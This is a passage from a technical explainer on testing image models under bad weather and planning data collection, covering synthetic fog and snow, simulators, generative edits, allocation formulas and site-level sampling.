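Suppose the network is wrong on 4% of clear-day images and on 24% of the same images with artificial snow. If 15% of deployment images have snow, errors on them would contribute 0.15 × 24% = 3.6 percentage points to the overall error rate, enough to justify a trip to photograph real snow. If the network were wrong on only 5% of the images with artificial snow, the trip could probably wait, provided artificial snow is a fair substitute for real snow.

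### Changing the pixels of a photograph

The simplest method uses a short program to add noise, blur or a weather effect to a labelled photograph, keeping the original label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. ImageNet-C applies 15 such *corruptions* at five strengths to ImageNet's validation images and gives a model's error rate on each of the 75 versions.

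*AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a vegetable disease classifier on artificially corrupted images instead of new field photographs. The classifier scored 99.57% on held-out images. It tolerated mild blur and JPEG compression, but noise and changes in brightness hurt its performance much more. The paper attributes this to the training photographs, which were all taken under controlled lighting. The result suggests that training photographs should include more varied light, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop in a real field.

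The programs that create ImageNet-C's corrupted images use no information about the scene. Their fog, for example, is a random haze pattern that covers near and far objects alike, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more.

### Computing fog from depth

A more realistic fog program also needs the distance d to the surface at each pixel, which can come from lidar or from a network that estimates depth from a single picture. It then applies the fog formula given earlier:

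I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and J is the object's clear-air brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. One example is a dark car on a lighter road, with fog brightness A = 0.8 and β = 0.03 per metre.

| | Clear air | Fog, car at 20 metres | Fog, car at 60 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light, t | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
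| Road beside it | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The result depends on the depth estimate. If the depth network places the farther car at 40 metres instead of 60, the car keeps 30% of its contrast instead of 17%. The formula also reduces the noise in the clear photograph along with the contrast, but a camera in real fog adds noise to a faint signal. Unless the program puts noise back, distant cars in artificial fog will be too easy to detect.

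In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined this fog with artificial darkness, rain and snow on 7,481 German driving images, and required each of three vehicle detectors to reach an F1 score of 0.65. YOLO11s scored highest on clear images (0.782) but was the only one to fall below 0.65 in medium fog with the darkest lighting, so a developer who chose a detector by its clear-weather score would have picked the wrong one for those conditions.

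Testing a detector on all 729 combinations of three weather effects at nine strengths takes a long time. An algorithm that picks the most informative combination to test next took about 69 tests on average to map where a detector passes and fails. The map is specific to the detector. Another detector's map was wrong 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% for the detector's own.

The edited images kept their original labels, so in the densest fog (β = 0.06) a car at 60 metres still counts as a miss if the detector doesn't find it, even though less than 3% of its contrast remains. Counting such misses is reasonable for estimating errors in deployment but misleading as a guide to collecting images, because more training images cannot help a detector find a car that is no longer visible.

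### Rendering a scene

A simulator builds the whole image from three-dimensional models. The developer specifies the objects, camera, light and weather, and the program renders the image and labels it using the objects' positions in the scene. SHIFT, a 2022 driving dataset made with the CARLA simulator, varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic, both in steps and gradually.

A network trained on simulated images may learn features specific to the simulator. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same runway approaches with five programs and found that a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four programs. They suspect that it had overfitted to X-Plane's runway models and textures. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. Because the tests used only artificial images, they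 do not show which program comes closest to a real landing.

The same coordinates can mark spots a few metres apart in different programs, which is enough to make the label for a runway corner wrong, so the team had to calibrate each source separately. They also discarded roughly a quarter of the planned images, including some where the camera was inside a hillside.

### Editing with an image generator

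Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion can produce an image of a dog in heavy snow without anyone building a 3D model of the dog or the snow. Two methods from 2023 use these generators for testing. Dataset Interfaces learns an artificial "word" for each class from the images in a labelled dataset, then combines that word with a described condition to prompt the generator. In LANCE, a language model changes one detail in a photograph's caption, an image generator edits the photograph to match, and the developer checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

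In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) added a way to control the strength of the change. For each class and condition, they trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion whose effect they could increase gradually, for example from a dusting of snow to snow that buries the object. They produced 192,168 images covering 14 changes of weather or style and tested more than 40 classifiers. Some rankings depended on the strength of the change. In the painting style, one vision transformer did better than its rivals when the effect was mild but worse when it was strong.

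One of the two sources of error their checks found is that classifiers make more mistakes on generated images even when the condition hasn't changed. A standard network scored 68% on ordinary generated images of ImageNet classes, and 74% when the researchers generated them using learned words like those in Dataset Interfaces. A fair test of snow therefore compares generated snowy images with generated clear ones. A developer who uses real clear photographs instead will blame the snow for errors that the generator caused.

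A strong edit can also remove the object. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a sample by hand to test filters for such failures. A filter based on CLIP caught 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but it also discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of these were just hard to recognise, so discarding them made the classifiers look more robust than they were. Their own filter caught 88% and wrongly discarded 12%. Edits can also make labels ambiguous. "Comic book" is one of ImageNet's classes, so a classifier that gives this answer for a cartoon of a dog is not clearly wrong.

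A generator that adds snow to an image also adds whatever tended to appear with snow in its training images, perhaps pine trees or winter coats. Dünkel and colleagues concede that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change.

### Driving world models

A *world model* generates video of what a vehicle would see next, given its actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can specify the car's path, the road layout and the other road users, or change the time of day or weather with a text prompt. The model generates camera images and matching lidar data. Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded, which is an appealing way to preview a new city.

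Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo gives no figures on how well the car's behaviour in these simulations matches its behaviour on the road. The flood example appeared about two months before a Waymo car drove into the flooded road in San Antonio. It isn't known whether the company had simulated a flood on a fast road. Such a simulation would have needed to get the water's depth and its effect on the car right, as well as its appearance.

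Waabi, another self-driving company, considers a simulator realistic if the driving system behaves in simulation as it would in the same real situation. Wayve, a British competitor, makes a similar claim about its GAIA-3 model. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says early studies show that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results. Without the underlying error rates, a developer cannot tell how closely the results match, or in which weather.

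The generators also have coverage gaps. *AutoAWG* (2026) presents a model that turns clear driving videos into fog, rain, snow or night. Its training data consists of a few thousand images from ACDC, the bad-weather driving set described earlier, and several hundred videos from another collection. The model produces convincing weather on streets that weren't in this data, but a kind of snow missing from the data may be missing from its output too. *RealWeather* (2026) gets around the shortage of matching clear and bad-weather videos by removing the weather from real footage, then training a model on the resulting pairs. This provides more training examples, but it still requires real footage of the weather.

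### How well artificial tests have predicted real performance

In early tests, robustness to artificially corrupted images was a poor guide to robustness on new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They compared the models' effective robustness, meaning their accuracy beyond what their ordinary ImageNet score would predict, on corrupted images and on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many techniques that helped with artificial noise and blur did not help with the new photographs.

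ImageNetV2 doesn't have unusually many images of fog or snow, though, so a fairer test compares artificial snow with real snow. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, and the real bad-weather images came from ACDC. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) had already run a similar comparison on 40 networks, using Stable Diffusion to redraw Cityscapes scenes in new conditions while keeping the original layout of roads, cars and people. The table gives the correlation between networks' scores on artificial and real images.

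| Real condition | ImageNet-C corruption | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Night | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | – | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The corruptions may have given weak results because they matched the real conditions poorly. Night was paired with "brightness", which makes a picture lighter and so was unlikely to resemble darkness. The fog corruption ignored distance. A simulator that computes fog from depth reached 0.82 in the tests by Loiseau and colleagues, although the two studies used different sets of networks.

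Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the correlation with ACDC was 0.76, and Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. That conclusion is too strong because, unlike Taori and colleagues, they did not subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy. A network that is better at everything will score higher on both tests even if the artificial images are unrealistic. In their data, scores on artificial frost correlated better with scores on real fog (0.68) than scores on artificial fog did.

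Loiseau and colleagues compared their results with ordinary accuracy on Cityscapes. For night, the correlation for generated images was more than twice that for ordinary accuracy, so the generated images added information. For fog and for a move to Indian roads, the two correlations were roughly equal. Only about 500 generated images were needed for a stable result.

A high correlation supports choosing one network over another, but it does not provide R(snow), because the correlation would still be perfect if every network scored 20 points higher on artificial snow than on real snow. The comparison by Dünkel and colleagues suggests this is a real risk. Their classifier stayed at about 95% accuracy in mild generated weather, and even at the strongest settings it did better than on real bad-weather photographs. They attribute the gap to other flaws in the real photographs, such as poor image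 quality, but those could easily accompany bad weather in deployment too.

Testing on simulated images can even lead to the wrong choice between two models. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested programs that work out a camera's path from its video. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 settings with simple pixel corruptions, while its rival, DROID-SLAM, did better in all 33 settings with effects that used depth or scene structure. The paper then compared results under combined effects, such as rain and altered contrast, with results on real drives. In the table, a positive number means DROID-SLAM's path was more accurate.

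| Real drive | Lead in the artificial version | Lead on the real drive |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 18.0 metres | 16.4 metres |
| Winter morning | 2.3 metres | 5.2 metres |
| Evening | 5.5 metres | −10.9 metres |

Testing on artificial evening images led to the wrong choice of program. The images were made by changing the brightness and contrast of the whole picture, but real evening images also have headlights, noise and longer exposures. Each condition had only one real drive, on a different route from the artificial test, so the close match between the artificial and real results for rain could be partly luck.

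### The same pictures under real light

When studies compare different routes, other factors could explain the results. Paired studies rule out many of these by testing the same picture with an artificial and a real version of a change. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a dark room built for this, where a camera photographs ImageNet pictures on a large screen while a computer controls the lamps and camera settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extended the idea to objects that don't emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, compared with two for the screen. Each kind of lighting is used with 27 combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, giving 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions.

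Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used these photographs to test whether corruptions can predict which pictures a classifier will get wrong after a real change. They made 18 corrupted versions of each original and averaged the probability the classifier gave the correct label. They expected the classifier to fail on the pictures with the lowest averages. They repeated this for 44 classifiers.

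In mild real conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest using corruptions included 67% of the failures on the screen and 45% of those on prints. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the original picture included 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would include about 20%. Corruptions therefore helped, but the classifier's confidence already provided much of the information. In the most extreme print conditions, which made up 86 of the 162 conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance.

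Wei and colleagues also predicted each classifier's overall accuracy in mild real conditions from its results on original and corrupted pictures. The typical error was about 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for predictions from written descriptions. But they had fitted the prediction to other classifiers' results on the same real photographs, which a developer with no real images cannot do. Photographs of flat pictures also don't show how accuracy changes with fog or any other effect that depends on distance.

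### Checking an artificial condition against a real one

Before relying on artificial snow, a developer can compare it with existing photographs of real snow. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for programs that count people in crowds, accepts an artificial rain or snow effect only if selected image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real photographs of that weather. The paper points out that passing this check does not establish whether models rank in the same order on artificial and real images. The developer has to run the models on both to find out.

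ACDC's paired photographs suit this check. The roadside developers could add artificial snow to the normal-weather photographs, label all the images for vehicles, and compare the error rates on artificial and real snow. They would also pass some photographs through the generator without changing the weather, to measure the errors the generator itself causes. Here are some invented results.

| Images | Error rate, ACDC scenes | Error rate, developers' own sites |
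|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 5% | 4% |
| Generated, same weather | 8% | 7% |
| Generated, snow | 26% | 22% |
| Real snow | 35% | Unknown |

On the ACDC scenes, artificial snow adds 26 − 8 = 18 percentage points of error and real snow adds 35 − 5 = 30, so artificial snow reproduces 60% of the effect. At the developers' own sites, artificial snow adds 15 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 25 points for real snow, and an estimated error rate of 4% + 25 = 29%. This estimate would still be too low, since the true rate in the roadside example was 40%. But if 15% of deployment images have snow, they would contribute an estimated 4.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, easily enough to justify collecting real images.

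The generator must not have trained on the images used for the check. *AutoAWG* learned to generate weather partly from ACDC, so it could perform better on ACDC than on other datasets. The developers should also repeat the check with several networks and, if possible, with other conditions. They may have no real images of smoke across a road to compare with, so they would have to use a correction measured on weather that they do have real images of. If artificial rain captures 90% of the real effect and artificial night only 30%, then 15 points of added error in artificial smoke could mean 17 to 50 points in real smoke.

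## Deciding which images to collect

The roadside developers can now estimate how often each condition will occur and, less precisely, how often their network will be wrong in it. To decide what to photograph first, they also need the cost of an error. The expected harm from condition c is

H(c) = q(c) R(c) k(c)

where q and R are the condition's share and error rate, as before, and k is the average cost of an error. Suppose the software switches on a sign that warns drivers of traffic at a junction. On a clear day most drivers would see the other vehicle anyway, so an error costs 1 unit. It costs more when drivers depend on the sign.

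| Condition | Share | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 images | Cost of an error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 59.9% | 4% | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| Clear night | 25% | 10% | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Snow | 15% | 40% | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Thick smoke | 0.1% | 50% | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |

Smoke causes 5 of the 1,095 errors but nearly half the harm. However, the ranking is sensitive to how much harm each error is assumed to do. If an error in smoke did 200 units of harm, snow would rank first, so the developers should try several plausible values.

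New photographs may help little in some harmful conditions. Suppose 2,000 new images of snow would lower the error rate in snow from 40% to 20%, but 2,000 of smoke would lower the rate in smoke only from 50% to 45%, because smoke hides the vehicles. The snow images would avoid 600 units of harm and the smoke images 150. The developers should photograph snow and deal with smoke in some other way.

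### Dividing a budget between conditions

Suppose the error rate in condition c falls with the number of training images n(c) as

R(c) = a(c) n(c)^(−b)

Here a measures how hard the condition is and b how quickly more images help. If b is 0.5, four times as many images halve the error rate. With a fixed total number of images, the best plan is one where moving an image from one condition to another cannot lower the overall error. The last image in each condition must therefore bring the same reduction, which means that b q(c) a(c) n(c)^(−(1+b)) is equal for all conditions. Solving for n(c) gives

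n(c) ∝ (q(c) a(c))^(1/(1+b))

The table applies this to 10,000 images, with b = 0.5, equal values of a, and deployment shares of 60%, 25% and 15%.

| Plan | Clear day | Clear night | Snow | Overall error, relative to the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rule | 5,116 | 2,854 | 2,030 | 1.00 |
| Same shares as deployment | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1.01 |
| Equal numbers | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 1.06 |
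| Hardly any snow | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 3.76 |

The rule gives snow a larger share of the training images than it has in deployment, but the exact split hardly matters as long as no important condition is nearly absent. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derived the same rule and found a similar pattern in experiments that varied the mix of animals and vehicles in a set of small photographs. Overall error changed little across the middle of the range and rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the images.

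The rule extends to unequal costs. If an error costs k(c) and an image costs s(c), n(c) is proportional to (q k a/s)^(1/(1+b)). With b = 0.5, if a snowy image costs eight times as much to take as the others, the number of snowy images relative to the others is a quarter of what it would be if all images cost the same.

Developers have to guess a and b or fit them to data, and b varies a lot. Rolf and colleagues estimated b at about 0.5 for animals and vehicles but only 0.13 to 0.20 for skin lesions. When b is 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times as many images. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found groups whose results did not improve with more data from those groups, which made the fitted curves very unstable.

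### When images of one condition affect another

The rule also assumes that a photograph of a clear night does not improve accuracy in snow. Rolf and colleagues proved, by adding a term that depends only on the total number of images, that the rule still holds if every image helps every condition by the same small amount. But an image usually helps most with the condition it shows.

Suppose a clear-day or clear-night image counts a tenth as much as a snowy image toward accuracy in snow, and the same ratio holds between conditions for accuracy on clear days and clear nights. The best plan then has about 5,710 images of clear days, 2,694 of clear nights and 1,596 of snow. If the ratio were above about a third, the best plan would include no snowy images. A developer should have strong evidence before relying on that much help from other conditions, since CLIP models trained without sketches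 recovered only part of the accuracy that sketches would have given them.

Extra images can also make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a network on 16,965 skin photographs, of which 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Removing that study raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. In *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish with sonar, adding distant rivers to the training data made counts for the Dungeness river worse, apparently because it diluted the data from a nearby river. In another *CFC26* comparison, training on many other rivers worked better than training only on the target river, and combining the two worked best.

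Balancing the groups is therefore a reasonable default but seldom the only good plan. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated a simplified classifier's average accuracy over four groups for 117,649 training mixes. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes scored above 91.8%. They also derived a rule for choosing which group to add next. On versions of Waterbirds and three other datasets, following this rule raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. They had chosen starting mixes where their theory predicted a large difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

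### Why sites and days count for more than images

Images from one site are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, S sites with m images each are worth about

Sm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images for estimating an average such as an error rate. With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 images from 10 sites are worth about 99 independent ones, and the same number from 200 sites about 1,700. Ten sites can never be worth more than 10/ρ = 100, however long the cameras run. The same calculation applies to days.

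Travel makes new sites expensive. If reaching a site costs C and each image costs s, the most efficient number of images per site is

m = √((C/s)(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a trip to a site costs £400, each labelled image costs £1, and images from the same site have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the optimal number is 60 images per site. A budget of £46,000 then pays for 100 sites, and their images are worth about 870 independent ones. Taking 1,000 images at each site would limit the same budget to about 33 sites, worth about 330 independent images.

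These formulas describe estimates of an average, but training seems to follow the same pattern. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports that the number of training locations mattered more than the amount of data for systems that navigate by camera. Doubling the locations cut failures in new places by about 15%, so halving the failures would take roughly 21 times as many locations. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person video for training robots, going from one scene to 16 improved results on unseen scenes, though these were measured indirectly rather than by a robot's success at a task.

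In a wildlife camera study, too, using more training pictures did not improve accuracy. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted an open wildlife classifier to 28 British classes and tested it on a separate citizen-science archive. The classifier averaged 87.9% accuracy when trained on all 42,719 pictures and 88.7% when trained on a random tenth of them. The smaller set probably covered most of the same sites, so the extra pictures repeated backgrounds already in it.

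But adding a few more sites may not be enough. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, accuracy at new cameras barely changed when the number of training cameras rose beyond two, and the researchers expected the gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow only with far more than ten. No single number of sites suits every task, but developers can estimate how many they need by training on 10, 20 and 40 sites, keeping the total number of images fixed, and plotting accuracy at held-out sites.

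Variety also matters in how properties such as shape and colour are combined. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested networks on new combinations of such properties. Accuracy improved when the training images covered more combinations, but not when they included more images of the same few.

*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) included travel costs in simulated surveys for models that make predictions from satellite images. Each survey started with clusters of places in a few regions and had a small budget to add more, at a higher price in regions it had not yet visited. The table shows R² for the models' predictions.

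| Task and added budget | More clusters in the same regions | As many cheap clusters as possible | Random clusters | Clusters chosen to represent different kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil fertility, Togo (500) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Consumption, India (2,000) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Tree cover, US (500) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

In Togo and India, randomly chosen places did better than a larger number of cheap ones, while in the US the choice hardly mattered. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs. The formula used to choose representative clusters is close to the allocation rule with b = 0.5.

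### Splitting sites and seasons between training and test

If the roadside system will go to new sites, its test images must come from sites that supplied no training images. For seasons, however, the developers should train on one winter and test on another. Holding out winter altogether would measure how a network trained without snow images performs on snow, but the developers intend to train on snow.

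A team with two years of images from 40 sites could train on the first year's images from 30 sites, then test separately on the second year's images from those sites, the first year's images from the other 10 sites, and the second year's images from those 10.

| Test images | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| Training sites, second year | Effect of a new year |
| Other 10 sites, first year | Effect of new sites |
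| Other 10 sites, second year | Both, as in deployment |

Afterwards they can retrain on everything for the released model, though they will no longer have an untouched test for it.

The number of test sites limits how precisely a model's average error rate can be estimated. If error rates vary between sites with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, ten sites give a 95% margin of about 6 points, even with thousands of images from each. Fergus found one model 2.6 points more accurate than another, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points after allowing for similarity within each burst of photographs. When he resampled whole contributors as a stand-in for sites, the interval widened to −0.2 to 4.6 points, so the lead might not hold at new sites.

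Images can also leak between training and test sets without anyone noticing. Fergus grouped his own images by camera, time and visual similarity before dividing them. Even so, 1,039 of the 21,640 images in the supposedly separate archive were exact copies of images in his collection. He removed every burst that contained a copy and reported a stricter test on contributors with no copies.

### Revising the plan after a first batch

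The developers can replace their guesses for a(c) with estimates after collecting some of the images. For example, they might collect the first 1,000 in the proportions of the original plan, train a network and find error rates of 4% on clear days, 8% on clear nights and 24% in snow. The formula a(c) = R(c) n(c)^b then gives a value for snow almost four times that for clear days. With these estimates, the rule allocates about 3,716 images to clear days, 2,707 to clear nights and 3,577 to snow, up from 2,030 for snow in the original plan.

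If they measured the 24% on 100 independent snowy images, the true rate could be from about 16% to 32%, and the right number of snowy images could be from about 3,000 to 4,000. This uncertainty is a good reason to collect images in several rounds. *Slice Tuner* (2020), which fits a separate curve to each part of a dataset, also found that the curves need refitting as data arrive, especially for parts that start small.

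A pilot is an unreliable basis for planning a much larger collection. Rolf and colleagues repeatedly drew pilots of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used curves fitted to each pilot to plan the next collection. The recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for 5,000 new reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000. On average, the plans still gave a lower error in the worse-performing genre than equal shares or population shares did.

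### Estimating how many images a target requires

A developer may also need to know how many images to collect in total. The usual method is to train the model on increasingly large subsets of the existing images, fit a curve to the scores, and find where the curve reaches the target score. *How many images do I need?* (2020) found that accuracy on wildlife photographs rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

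Small errors in such a curve cause large errors in the estimated number of images needed. If error falls as a n^(−b), where n is the number of images, reaching an error rate R takes (a/R)^(1/b) images. With b = 0.2, a curve that underestimates error by 10% leads the developer to collect only 59% of the images needed.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested how well four types of curve predict accuracy and the number of images needed on several vision tasks. Their network needed about 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images had errors of 1 to 6 points in accuracy and 120,000 to 310,000 in the number of images. One curve fitted to about 125,000 images predicted that 4.5 million would be needed.

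Three of the four curves usually underestimated how much data was needed. The researchers corrected for this by aiming slightly above the real target, with a margin they had tuned on an older dataset, and by collecting in up to five rounds. The final collections were between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum. The researchers simulated the rounds from measured learning curves rather than collecting new images.

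The method also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. It can estimate the value of another 10,000 autumn photographs, but a developer with no snowy images has no curve from which to estimate the value of collecting some.

### Learning the mix from metadata

In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) used metadata to choose the next batch of images without assuming a formula for the error. They worked with RarePlanes, a set of aerial images of aircraft, divided into images with snow, where white planes are hard to see, and images without it.

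Their program trains detectors on 100 different mixes of the images already collected, with ten repeats per mix, and tests each detector on images with the same share of snow as in deployment. It then uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface to noisy measurements, to predict accuracy from the numbers of snowy and other images. The surface is reliable only up to the numbers already collected, so the program chooses the next batch by finding the best change in mix for smaller datasets with the same proportions as the full set. This relies on the assumption that the best change for the full set is similar.

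The researchers started with 100 images, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were snowy, and added 50 at a time up to 1,000. They compared the new method with four fixed rules: only snow, no snow, half snow, and 10% snow, the deployment share. Adding only snow became clearly worse after about 250 images. The other three rules and the new method performed about equally well.

The method avoided a bad choice that a developer might easily make because snow was the harder condition, but it did no better than matching the deployment share. In two smaller experiments, on spam emails and handwritten digits, it did better than choosing each batch's mix at random, though on the emails it was barely better than drawing items at random from the whole pool. In all three aircraft runs, the method ended with about 30% snow, which is the share the allocation rule would give if b were 0.5 and snow were two and a half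 times as hard as other conditions.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. Each aircraft run took about a month on a shared supercomputer. The researchers repeated one decision with different random mixes and counted choosing mostly snow-free images as a good decision. The program did so about 90% of the time with 100 mixes and every time with 200. So far the method handles only two categories, requires known deployment shares for both, and can't estimate the value of a condition with no images.

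### When a condition cannot be collected

Some conditions are too rare, dangerous or seasonal to photograph before launch. Developers can instead exclude them from the operational design domain (ODD). If a weather feed switches the roadside system off in snow but misses 5% of snowy images, snow's contribution to the total error rate falls from 6.0 percentage points to 0.3. However, the system is then off about 15% of the time, and someone has to decide what drivers see while it is off.

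Adding another sensor makes sense when more images would not help. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) recommends collecting new features instead of new examples once a model is close to the limit set by noise in the data. If doubling the number of snowy images from another dataset barely lowers the error rate, and people also miss vehicles in the same images, the camera is probably the limit. A radar or a detector under the road could find vehicles that don't show up in the camera's images. But the old images have no readings from the new sensor, so the developers must collect new data for any model that combines the two.

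A system can also refer an image to a person. If a check costs s, an error costs k and the person is always right, referral is cheaper whenever the probability of an error exceeds s/k. With a £2 check and a £50 error, the threshold is 4%. The 40% error rate in snow far exceeds this, so the developers should refer every snowy image rather than rely on the network's confidence, which may stay high in snow. They also need enough staff for the first heavy snowfall, when many sites will refer images at once.

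Abstaining makes a system less useful. SpeciesNet, a global wildlife classifier, gives a broader label such as "deer family" when it is unsure of the species. In Fergus's tests, it had the highest average precision of four models (0.911) but the lowest recall (0.605), partly because many of those broad labels received no credit. A warning sign has to respond within seconds, so a better fallback is to leave it on whenever it snows.

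The last option is to launch in stages. The roadside developers could start in spring at a few sites. During the first snowfalls, they could keep the sign on continuously while the network runs in the background and staff label its images. Drivers would not depend on the network's answers, and the developers would get the snowy images they lacked. Before relying on the network, they should count snowy days rather than images. After 30 independent snowy days without a serious failure, such failures could still occur on up to about 10% of snowy days. A weather feed does not cover smoke or a dirty lens, so the developers also need to test the live images for distribution shift and have people regularly check a random sample.
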